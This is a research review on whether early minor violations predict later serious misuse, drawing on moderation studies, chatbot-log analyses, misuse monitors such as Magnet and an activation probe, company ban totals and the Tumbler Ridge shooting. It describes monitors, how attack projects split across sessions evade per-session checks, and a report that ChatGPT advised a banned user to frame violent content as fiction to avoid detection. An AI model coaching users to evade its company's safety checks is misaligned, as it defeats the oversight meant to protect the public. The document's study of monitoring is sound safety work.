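*Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2015) is the closest academic test of whether an account's early behaviour predicts later trouble. It covers every comment posted over 18 months on CNN (news), Breitbart (political news) and IGN (computer games). Moderators on these sites permanently banned between 1.7% and 3.3% of users. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to distinguish banned users from equally active users who had not been banned, based on each user's first ten posts. The model used the wording of the posts, the user's activity patterns,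 other users' reactions and moderators' deletions.

It reached a mean AUC of 0.82, and 0.80 with only the first five posts. Most of the violence-risk tools scored lower, even though they used much more information. The share of posts that moderators had already deleted reached 0.73 on its own.

Half the users in the test set had been banned and half had not, so the model's 74% accuracy is a poor guide to how it would do on a real website. If it were right about 74% of both groups, about 9% of the users it flagged on CNN would later be banned, and about 5% on IGN. More than nine in ten alerts would be false, even for an outcome as common as a ban from a comment section. The true percentages of correct alerts might be higher, because the model was somewhat better at telling banned users apart from all other users than from equally active ones.

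This accuracy may be partly circular, because moderators produced both the signal and the outcome. Cheng and colleagues found that moderators deleted more of the later posts by users they eventually banned than of those users' early posts of similar quality. The moderators seem to have grown less patient with them. But the model reached 0.79 without any information about deletions, so circularity can't explain most of its success.

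Banned users also fell into two groups of about equal size. Moderators deleted more than half of the posts of one group, usually from the start, and the model caught 99% of these users. The others behaved much like everyone else until the second half of their time on the site. Early signals worked much less well for them, and the model caught only 41%. Prediction was also harder from posts written longer before the ban.

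These data show some evidence of escalation. Paid raters, who saw early and late posts in shuffled order, scored them for appropriateness from 1 to 5. On CNN, banned users' scores fell from 3.0 to 2.3, while other users' scores fell from 3.5 to 3.2. However, users get banned after a bad spell, so their last posts before a ban will look worse than their earlier ones even if their behaviour fluctuates without getting worse overall.

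Cheng and colleagues also compared pairs of users whose first five posts were of similar quality. In each pair, moderators had deleted at least four of one user's posts and at most one of the other's. The user with more deletions tended to write worse posts than the other over the next five. The deletions may have contributed to this, much as labelling theory holds that a criminal conviction can lead to further offending, or moderators may have noticed something that the quality score missed.

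### Bad users or bad days

An account's past misbehaviour is a more useful signal if it comes from stable traits rather than passing circumstances. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested the role of circumstances. They gave 667 people either an easy quiz or one so hard that most did badly, to put them in a good or bad mood. Each person then commented on a political article, below either three civil comments or three abusive ones. Two experts who didn't know the conditions judged which new comments were trolling, meaning offensive, irrelevant or deliberately provocative. They classed 35% of new comments as trolling when the quiz was easy and the earlier comments were civil, and 68% when the quiz was hard and the earlier comments were abusive.

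The team then examined 16.5 million comments on CNN's website. Users with no earlier flagged posts wrote 26% of the posts flagged as abusive. To see what a first flag predicts, the team paired users from the same discussion who had written the same number of posts and had no earlier flags. One user in each pair had a post flagged in that discussion, and the other did not. In their next discussion, 4.6% of the flagged users' posts were flagged, compared with 2.1% of the other users' posts.

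This comparison is fairer than the ones from YouTube and Xbox because it holds activity constant, and the ratio is only a little over two. Mood may explain some of the difference, since the chance of a second flag was highest when the user posted again within five minutes and fell as more time passed. People who had only taken part in a discussion next to someone else's flagged post were also slightly more likely to be flagged next time (2.2% against 1.7%).

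A model that predicted which posts would be flagged had an AUC of 0.74 when it used the preceding posts in the discussion, compared with 0.66 when it used the user's whole record. But the researchers excluded banned users because they wanted to study ordinary people. Banned users' records would have been the most informative, so the study probably understates how much a long record can reveal.

Wulczyn and colleagues found that almost 80% of the personal attacks on Wikipedia in 2015 came from more than 9,000 users who had each made fewer than five. Another 34 users, with more than 20 attacks each, accounted for almost 9%. Moderating those 34 users would take little effort and prevent a noticeable share of the harm, but most of it would remain. The attacks may have been concentrated among fewer people than these figures show, because the study counted each unregistered internet address as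 a separate user, and one person can use several.

Misleading posts on X were more concentrated. About 64% of the accounts with any corrected posts had only one, and the remaining 36% wrote 76% of all corrected posts. An AI company would gain less from watching repeat violators if its misuse resembled the Wikipedia pattern than if it resembled the pattern on X, and it would have to count violations per account to find out which it has.

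### What expiry dates and separate counts assume

When a strike expires, the company stops treating the violation as relevant to what the user will do next, so every strike system includes an implicit prediction, tested or not. Strikes expire after 90 days on YouTube and TikTok. They last six months on Xbox, according to the gaming site Press Start, and one year on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025). Meta also ignores most violations in posts that were already more than 90 days old, but looks back four years for more severe ones, which implies that severe violations stay informative for longer.

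The data from X suggest that 90 days is too short if the only aim is prediction. Of the accounts with a second correction within 180 days, roughly three in ten received it after day 90, though fewer accounts had 180 days of follow-up. The risk did decline over time, since the first four days brought half as many second corrections as days 90 to 180. Gradually reducing a strike's weight would fit this pattern better than counting it in full until a fixed date and then ignoring it.

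A fixed window also favours accounts whose violations are spread out. YouTube closes a channel after three strikes in any 90 days. A channel that broke a rule every 46 days would commit about eight violations a year without ever reaching three in one window, while another could be closed for three violations in a single month. YouTube can still close the first channel for repeated violations, but the strike count alone would not trigger this. Letting strikes expire also gives people a reason to behave and spares them a lifelong penalty for an old mistake, and a company may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy for that.

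Counting violations separately by policy or feature also assumes that one violation predicts more of the same kind. Since 2023, YouTube has given a separate warning for each policy, and a creator can have a warning lifted by taking a training course and going 90 days without breaking that policy again. TikTok bans an account that reaches a set number of strikes within one policy or feature, and the number is lower for more harmful violations.

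TikTok's finding that over 75% of repeat violators stay within one category supports this design, but less strongly than it appears to. If 70% of all violations fell into one category and 10% into each of three others, two violations picked at random would be in the same category 52% of the time, even if nobody specialised. Nobody can tell how much of the 75% reflects people's habits unless TikTok publishes the sizes of its categories.

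Counting strikes separately for each policy or feature can also miss a user who commits a few violations of every kind. TikTok therefore bans accounts with a high total across all policies and features. An AI company has more reason to worry about this, because the parts of a single fraud could each break a different rule.

Xbox adds an account's strikes into one total and gives more strikes for more severe violations. In the examples that Press Start gives, swearing or cheating might earn one strike and hate speech three, with a maximum of eight. This scale may be reasonable for punishment, but using it to predict misuse would assume that three outbursts of swearing are as worrying as one hateful message. Neither Xbox's figures nor the academic studies test whether frequent minor violations are as strong a warning as a grave one.

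## What AI conversation logs and monitoring tests show

Chatbot conversations are mostly private, so outsiders can't study them as easily as posts on social platforms. But some users have agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, and these logs show how often weak signals appear and how often they are correct. Researchers have also tested monitors that check whole sessions, or several sessions at once, for misuse, though mostly on cases the researchers built themselves.

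### How common and how reliable weak signals are

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 1.5 million user messages from 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, an average of about two messages per conversation. They used two detectors. One was a list of word patterns for eight kinds of hostility or pressure aimed at the assistant, such as insults, threats and jailbreak attempts. The other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags content such as harassment, hate, sexual material and violence. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of the messages and 6.82% of the conversations.

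The conversations took place between April and August 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models, and on a related demonstration site. Many visitors go there to test what a model will do, so Zeng and colleagues warn against treating these rates as typical of ordinary use. The moderation classifier found harassment or hate in the user's messages in 0.54% of conversations with one model and 7.21% with another. Most of this gap was already present in the first message, before the model had replied, so it depended mainly on which users came to a model and what they wanted to try. A company therefore can't assume that another product's flag rate is normal for its own. *WildChat* (2024), which describes another public collection of conversations, reports that at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

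The two detectors in the Arena study seldom flagged the same messages. The word list flagged 31,755 messages, and the moderation classifier flagged 16,484 for harassment or hate, but only 3,240 messages were in both groups. Zeng and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

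The two detectors gave the same answer for 97.21% of messages. But both left nearly all messages unflagged, so two unrelated detectors with the same flag rates would have agreed on 96.83%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.12, where 1 means the detectors always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce.

The detectors disagreed partly because they detect different things. The moderation classifier misses an instruction to ignore all earlier rules because it contains nothing toxic, while the word list misses a polite request for a racist joke because it doesn't insult the assistant.

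Many flags were also wrong. A language model checked samples of the flagged messages and counted a flag as correct only if the user was directing the jailbreak, threat, insult or profanity at the assistant, rather than quoting someone, writing fiction or asking for a translation. It found that 82% of the jailbreak flags were correct, compared with 49% of the threat flags, 30% of the insult flags and 12% of the profanity flags. Of the messages that only the moderation classifier had flagged for harassment or hate, 8% were aimed at the assistant, and most of the others asked for toxic content. Zeng and colleagues estimate that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of messages, whereas the word list and the harassment and hate categories together flagged 3.00%.

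### What unreliable flags do to an account's score

A company that adds up flags will give high scores to people who write a lot. If each message had a 4.96% chance of a flag, independently of the others, 64% of users would have at least one flag after 20 messages. But real flags are not independent. In the Arena conversations, the odds of the word list flagging a message were about 27 times as high if it had flagged the user's previous message. One angry conversation can therefore add more to an account's score than several weeks of occasional violations. A company could reduce this problem by counting days or conversations with a flag rather than flagged messages.

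The model's replies may also affect the score. The word list flagged 3.16% of messages that followed an apology from the assistant, and 1.66% of other follow-up messages. Refusals had a similar association with hostility in the next message. Difficult conversations may produce both these replies and the hostility, so this doesn't prove that the replies provoke users. But if refusals do provoke some people, a company that makes its model more cautious with a flagged user may raise that user's score.

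Even a correct flag may be weak evidence about the person. Jailbreak flags were the most accurate in the Arena study, but the 6,403 messages with such a flag contained only 2,199 different texts. *WildChat* likewise found that many jailbreak prompts were exact copies of ones circulating online. A simple count of flags doesn't distinguish someone who pastes in a popular prompt from someone who spends an evening writing one, although the second person has shown more determination.

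In the Arena study, among conversations with at least 12 user messages, flags for insults, threats and similar hostility rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to growing frustration. The rise occurred within single sessions, and the published data contain no user identifiers, so nobody can use them to check whether the same people later did something worse.

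### How many image flags reviewers confirm

Flags for illegal images can be much more reliable. In November 2026, OpenAI offered vetted organisations a free classifier that detects possible child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarises the tests by OpenAI and its partners.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. By that estimate, each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct. The estimate doesn't give the share of flags that are correct, which could rise from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

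The partners' results are more informative. At fal, one of the early testers, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were new abuse material, meaning images not identified in earlier cases. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 72% covers only high-confidence flags, and a ban also depends on the company's rules and the rest of the case. A third partner, SafetyKit, reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, but this figure doesn't measure how many flags were correct.

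Reviewers can confirm an image more easily than a threat because the image itself is usually the offence. These results aren't evidence that a minor signal predicts serious misuse, because a user who uploads abuse material has already committed serious misuse.

The classifier also misses some victims more often than others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If errors on different images were independent, an account with two abusive images would escape detection 15% of the time in the first group and 1% to 2% of the time in the others. A lack of flags is therefore weaker evidence of innocence for some accounts than for others. Rodriguez and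 colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. Other developers of such classifiers have not done so, so nobody can tell whether their tools do better.

### Magnet and the parts of a harmful project

The monitors discussed so far evaluate one message or image at a time. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested a monitor that combines a user's activity across sessions. Magnet tracks what the AI system has produced for each user rather than what the user says they want.

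Experts first break each type of attack into the parts that it requires. For phishing (stealing passwords through fake messages and websites), these might include a form that collects passwords, an e-mail template and instructions for putting a page online. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and records a 1 for every part on the list that it contains and a 0 for every part that it doesn't. Magnet then combines the sessions with the logical operation OR, so a part counts as present in the user's record if it has appeared in any session. For example, with three parts on the list:

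| | Password form | E-mail template | Hosting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User's record | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Magnet flags a user when their record contains a set fraction of the parts for any attack. Harmless sessions and repeat copies of the same form don't count toward that fraction. Unlike a single risk score, the flag lets the employee reviewing it see which parts the user has and which are missing.

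To create test data, Isak and Dressman had AI agents carry out two projects, phishing and making an incendiary device. Experts divided each project into steps. A new pair of agents, one playing the user and one the assistant, completed each step without seeing the earlier conversations. A language model graded the combined results against a checklist, and the project counted as a success if the results met at least half the points. For comparison, Isak and Dressman used real conversations from WildChat and, apparently, attack runs that had failed.

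Magnet was tested against two other monitors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other searched a user's whole history for the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks, then had a language model give one verdict on all 20. All three monitors used the same language model as the judge.

Isak and Dressman don't report false-positive rates, but the rates can be calculated. They describe the test set as balanced, and their percentages fit exactly if 168 scenarios were harmful and 168 were not. The counts in the next table assume that split.

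| Monitor | Harmful scenarios caught | Harmless scenarios flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 (1.8%) | 96.2% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 (4.2%) | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 (3.6%) | 95.5% |

Magnet, which pools sessions, caught 51 more harmful scenarios than the monitor that judged sessions separately, and raised only three more false alarms. Its advantage over the other pooling monitor was only five scenarios, which could easily be due to chance. Adding harmless sessions to the attacks had little effect, which is encouraging because real users who misuse a model probably also use it for ordinary work.

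These results are evidence for accumulation but not for escalation. Harmful projects were easier to detect when a monitor examined their parts together, but each simulated attacker pursued a harmful goal from the first step, and none moved from a minor violation to a worse one. Magnet also does not use the order of the sessions, so reversing them would not change its verdict. It detects projects that are already under way and does not predict what a user with one refused request will do a year later.

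The results also don't show how Magnet would treat a harmless customer with a long history. Parts are never removed from the record, so a web developer who has built login pages, written password-reset e-mails and put websites online could gradually collect much of the phishing list. With only 168 harmless scenarios, the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.6% and 7.6%. On a service with 100 million accounts, even the lower rate would mean 1.6 million false flags. The company could reduce false flags by requiring a larger fraction of the parts, but it would then miss more attacks or catch them later.

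### Reading the model's internal activity

Fewer false flags in each session would also help monitors that pool sessions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, a detector from the company Reflection AI. The probe uses the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each word or piece of a word. Because the probe is tiny compared with the model and reuses activations the model has already computed, it can score a conversation continuously with little extra computation. It can raise an alert while a user's request is still coming in or the model is still answering.

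Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages from sessions in which AI agents carried out tasks. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate dataset. On new test sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, caught 72.7% of the harmful passages when calibrated the same way. In one simulated session, a user described destroying a company's financial records as a routine clean-up, and the probe flagged the request but Kimi K3 did not.

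The probe also flagged most of the recorded attacks that had got past the model's own safeguards. Of all attack attempts, 8.27% had succeeded before monitoring, but only 0.56% succeeded without the probe flagging them by the end of the model's response.

The false-positive rate depended heavily on the type of traffic. At the same 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. In a test with 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests, it flagged 78.7% of the harmful requests and 5.73% of the harmless ones. A stricter setting, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, reduced these rates to 67.6% and 2.00%, and the rate for coding sessions to 0.09%.

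At the strict setting, three general-purpose language models caught between 53% and 62% of the harmful requests and flagged only one or two of the 750 harmless ones. A flag from one of these models was probably stronger evidence of a harmful request than a flag from the probe, although one or two false alarms are too few for a precise estimate.

The probe scores sessions, not accounts, so a company would have to decide how to combine its flags. Suppose a programmer runs 200 harmless sessions a year. If each session has an independent 0.56% chance of being flagged, the programmer has a 67% chance of at least one false flag. At the strict setting, with a rate of 0.09%, the chance is 16%. A rule that acted on any single flag would affect many regular customers even if the detector were right about more than 99% of their sessions.

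Requiring a second flag would help less if the probe repeatedly flagged the same people's harmless work. None of these tests measured how often that happens, but a company could do so by counting the flags each confirmed harmless customer receives in a year.

### From test sets to real accounts

Harmful cases are far more common in these tests than they would be on a real service. Half of Magnet's scenarios and 2,828 of the 6,282 sessions in the main test of the probe were harmful. About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct in its test, but if only 1 in 100,000 accounts were assembling such a project, about 1 in 4,800 flags would be correct at the same error rates.

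The people who build a test also decide what the user intends in each case. In Magnet's data, the simulated user wants to steal passwords because an expert wrote a plan for doing so. Even more clearly, in some of the test conversations in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a language model writes the assistant's refusal after being told that the subtasks are evidently "being assembled for a harmful purpose". On a real service, nobody tells the monitor the user's purpose, and working it out is the hardest part of the job.

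Other test sets rely on judgements about the text alone. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) sorted 990 prompts into benign, borderline and harmful. GPT-4 suggested a category for each prompt, and two AI safety experts discussed any disagreements until they agreed on every borderline or harmful label. This is a reasonable way to grade content, but the labels were not based on what any real person intended.

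More than half of the sessions in the probe's main test came from real use of AI systems, which makes that test more realistic than Magnet's. Alfano and colleagues found these sessions harder for the probe than simulated ones. But a language model judged from the text whether each passage was harmful. If its answers to a series of policy questions did not all lead to the same conclusion, the team left the passage unlabeled and excluded it from the evaluation. The reported accuracy therefore excludes many of the ambiguous passages that a company's reviewers would have to handle.

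The monitors that matter most are the ones large AI companies use on their own services, and Mariaccia and colleagues note that these are not available for independent evaluation. They may perform better or worse than the monitors in published tests, and they may use payment details and account histories that no public test set contains.

### Following real users over time

A study of real users could avoid many of these problems, but nobody appears to have published one that links a person's early minor flags to later serious misuse of an AI system. The closest research follows users for other reasons. For example, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses WildChat to study how the way people ask for things develops, rather than what they ask for.

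WildChat is the most promising public source. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the conversations. The data include a hash of each user's internet address, a code that hides the address but is the same each time it appears. *WildVis* (2024) describes a tool that displays all the conversations from one hashed address. Its developers used it to retrieve all 15 conversations from an earlier study of journalists who had the chatbot paraphrase existing articles. They also found a user who apparently worked for an immigration firm and had disclosed clients' sensitive information. Both searches started from suspicious conversations and looked for others from the same address, so they can't show how often an early sign isn't followed by anything worse.

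Researchers could test the same data more systematically. They could treat each address as an account, compare addresses with and without an early flag, and apply the tests for escalation and accumulation described earlier.

The main obstacle is that most users appear only once. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed 2.5 million WildChat conversations from 1.8 million hashed IP addresses, an average of 1.4 per address, so at least 62% of the addresses must have had just one conversation. If 1 in 100,000 users turned to serious misuse, the whole collection would contain about 18 of them, and many would have no earlier conversation to examine.

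An address is also a poor substitute for an account. To remove shared networks, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excluded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but about a fifth of all conversations, and probably some of the heaviest individual users. One person can also use several addresses. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story writing in WildChat, linked conversations that seemed to come from the same user at different addresses. It also notes that the latest version of the data omits some users who asked to be removed. If people with something to hide were more likely to ask, the remaining data would understate serious misuse.

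People planning a serious crime may also avoid a service that tells them it will publish their conversations. Even if researchers interpreted every log correctly, they couldn't tell from the logs what users did afterwards.

AI companies have better data. Bing Copilot identifies users by account logins and cookies, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* describes as far more reliable than hashed addresses, but those conversations can't be released to the public.

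## What AI companies' enforcement reports and individual cases show

The companies that hold full account histories publish little from them except totals and descriptions of individual cases. The totals cover millions of accounts but contain almost no detail about any of them. The case descriptions are detailed but concern people who drew attention because they had done something serious or seemed about to.

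### Anthropic's ban totals

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety work, reports how many accounts the company banned in each half-year, how many appeals it received, and how many bans it overturned on appeal. Anthropic published the earliest figures below in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the latest in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last two columns are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

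| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned per appeal | Overturned per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage is an error rate. There were only three to five appeals for every 100 bans, and the people who appealed were probably not typical of everyone banned. Someone who needs a paid account for work has more reason to appeal than a spammer who can open another account in minutes. That person is probably also more likely to be innocent.

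The two percentages lead to very different estimates of wrongful bans. If every banned user who didn't appeal in the first half of 2026 deserved the ban, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts. If those users were innocent as often as the ones who appealed, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million. Both estimates assume that the company decided every appeal correctly and that the appeals it counted in each period concerned bans from that period.

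An appeal also determines only whether the user broke a rule. Even if Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts without a mistake, it might still not know whether any of their owners would have gone on to do something worse.

The totals also combine bans for very different reasons. In August 2025, the only grounds for a ban that Anthropic (2025) mentioned were violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out forbidden uses. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. If the total includes bans for region violations, a student whose only violation was using Claude for homework from an unsupported country counts as much as someone banned for building ransomware.

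Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic doesn't break the total down, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from region enforcement, more users, better detection, or people opening accounts in bulk. A few organisations opening accounts in bulk could produce thousands of bans. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

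In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 child safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects such reports. Most, 12,614, concerned images that matched known abuse material. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child. Even if every report involved a different banned account, these would make up only 0.13% of all banned accounts.

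A year earlier, Anthropic had reported 613 pieces of content in six months. At that time it used only image matching. It later added classifiers, so much of the increase may reflect better detection. The company also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports.

### What OpenAI and the EU reports disclose

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 but gives no total for bans. It also lists the number of government requests for user data, which differ from referrals because the authorities contact the company first.

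On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI didn't say how many referrals led to an arrest, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Mother Jones (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 800 million, which would mean roughly one referral that quarter for every 4 million users. OpenAI had said in April that it handles most violations, including most bans for violence, without contacting anyone except the user.

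OpenAI also promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. It will include anonymised examples and supporting data, but OpenAI has not committed to particular statistics, such as the number of bans.

According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. This new safeguard could help show whether repeated endings predict serious misuse better than a single one. OpenAI would have to report how many users with one, two or three ended conversations it later referred to the police, and how many it never referred. It would also have to stop reviewers from treating the earlier endings as a reason for referral.

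Both companies also publish reports under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires online services to describe how they moderate content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of the Claude.ai website, from May to December 2025. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company sorts its actions by type of violation, method of detection and type of restriction. These categories give some indication of severity, but OpenAI counts actions rather than accounts, so removing a post and closing the account behind it count as two. OpenAI also files warnings under "suspension", so treating every action in that category as a suspension would overstate how many users had lost access.

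More data may follow, because the European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine. According to Outlook Business' *ChatGPT enters EU's tougher digital rulebook*, OpenAI has four months to meet additional obligations, including assessing risks to public security.

### What the totals leave out

To work out whether minor violations predict serious ones, outsiders would need four things that these totals lack:

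- **Severity.** Anthropic's ban total doesn't separate spam from malware.
- **Earlier flags.** Neither company reports how many of the users it banned or referred already had minor violations on record.
- **Later conduct.** The totals end with the ban or referral.
- **Denominators.** Anthropic doesn't publish the number of active accounts next to its bans, and OpenAI doesn't publish the number of accounts its reviewers considered for referral.

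The companies could supply some of this from existing records. OpenAI could calculate what share of the accounts it reported to NCMEC had an earlier, unrelated minor violation, and the same share for a random sample of other accounts of similar age and activity. Dividing the first share by the second would give a likelihood ratio for one kind of serious misuse.

Government requests for user data could provide a measure of serious misuse that doesn't depend on a company's own filters. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts in response to legal demands such as search warrants. It could check how many of those accounts it had flagged before the demand arrived. A warrant doesn't prove guilt, and some of the accounts may belong to victims or witnesses, so the company would need to know how each case ended. Anthropic's *Government requests* lists only two demands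 for content in the same period, covering eight accounts.

### What threat-intelligence reports can show

Some companies also publish threat-intelligence reports, which describe how particular people or groups misused their models. Anthropic says it chose the cases in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) because they "clearly illustrate emerging trends", and it calls them representative of broader patterns in its monitoring. Even if they are, they represent users whom Anthropic had caught misusing Claude, not everyone who behaved similarly at the start.

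In one case that looks like escalation, a user with limited coding skills moved from simple scripts to sophisticated tools with Claude's help. The user added facial recognition and dark web searches to a basic toolkit for exposing people's private information, and turned a simple script generator into a program for producing malware that security software would struggle to detect. Anthropic banned the user and had no confirmation that anyone had deployed the malware.

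This case is better evidence of growing skill than of worsening intentions, since the user may have wanted working malware from the start. Anthropic doesn't date the stages or say whether its filters flagged the early scripts.

In another case that resembles accumulation, fraudsters posing as recruiters asked Claude to rewrite their clumsy English to sound like a native speaker's and to write interview questions. Honest recruiters ask for the same things. If 100 fraudsters and 2 million honest users made such requests, every fraudster's history would contain one, but only about 1 in 20,000 of the users who made them would be a fraudster.

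Anthropic describes its intelligence team as a safety net that looks for harm its standard detection has not caught. Some users in its reports may therefore have had no earlier flags, but the company doesn't say how many.

The selection is similar in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It assigns code names to "actors observed to be abusing AI", so it includes only users who were caught. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a case in which operators in China had Claude score social media posts for political sensitivity and flag people for "control". The first requests from a company that moderates a forum might look much the same, since it might also ask Claude to score posts.

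The reports are still useful for choosing which early signs to test. A company could list what the users in its reports asked for in their first week, then search a random sample of accounts for the same requests. It could then keep the signs that rarely turned up in the sample.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

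OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June. Its automated system had flagged her account after she described scenarios involving gun violence, and employees then reviewed it. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the employees considered both whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company decided not to tell the police because it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

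CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but the department responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that political or public relations concerns played any part.

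After the ban, she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but says it discovered this account only after her name became public. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises the findings of Mark Follman of Mother Jones, who reviewed large parts of her chat history. She told ChatGPT about the ban, and it reportedly advised her to present violent content as fictional or hypothetical so that OpenAI would not flag it again. The two accounts contained long fantasies about mass killings, discussions of firearms and explosives, and talk of becoming notorious. On the day of the attack, she asked what times school shootings happen. Follman asked OpenAI whether it had ever flagged the second account, but got no answer.

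In a court filing that became public in December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). It accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It also said that she had complained about the newer versions of ChatGPT after a series of safer answers and announced that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

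Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. According to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 38 lawsuits over the shooting had reached the federal court in San Francisco by late September, including one from the province of British Columbia. The lawsuits rely partly on a 1976 California ruling about a psychotherapist's duty to act on a patient's threat. Sharma notes that no court has applied this duty to an AI company, and OpenAI denies having such a duty.

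More of the evidence may become public. OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). But *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that a judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations in the court documents secret and allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on weapons. The parties were still negotiating over the complete logs.

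### Whether the first signal was minor

The June 2025 flag was a low-severity signal only in the sense that typing the scenarios harmed nobody. OpenAI didn't treat it as minor. It closed the account, and its staff discussed calling the police. The scenarios are closer to leakage, although nobody has published enough of the June conversations to show whether she had revealed an actual plan or only a fantasy. The case is therefore a poor test of whether minor violations lead to serious ones, and is mainly evidence about how a company should respond to disturbing talk of violence.

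The refusals are a better candidate for low-severity signals, since one refused request would usually count as minor. But published reports on OpenAI's filing don't include the dates of the 1,800 refusals, how they were split between the two accounts, or how many refusals other heavy users get. The count would have been a strong reason to look at her account only if few other users, including people who write violent fiction, get as many.

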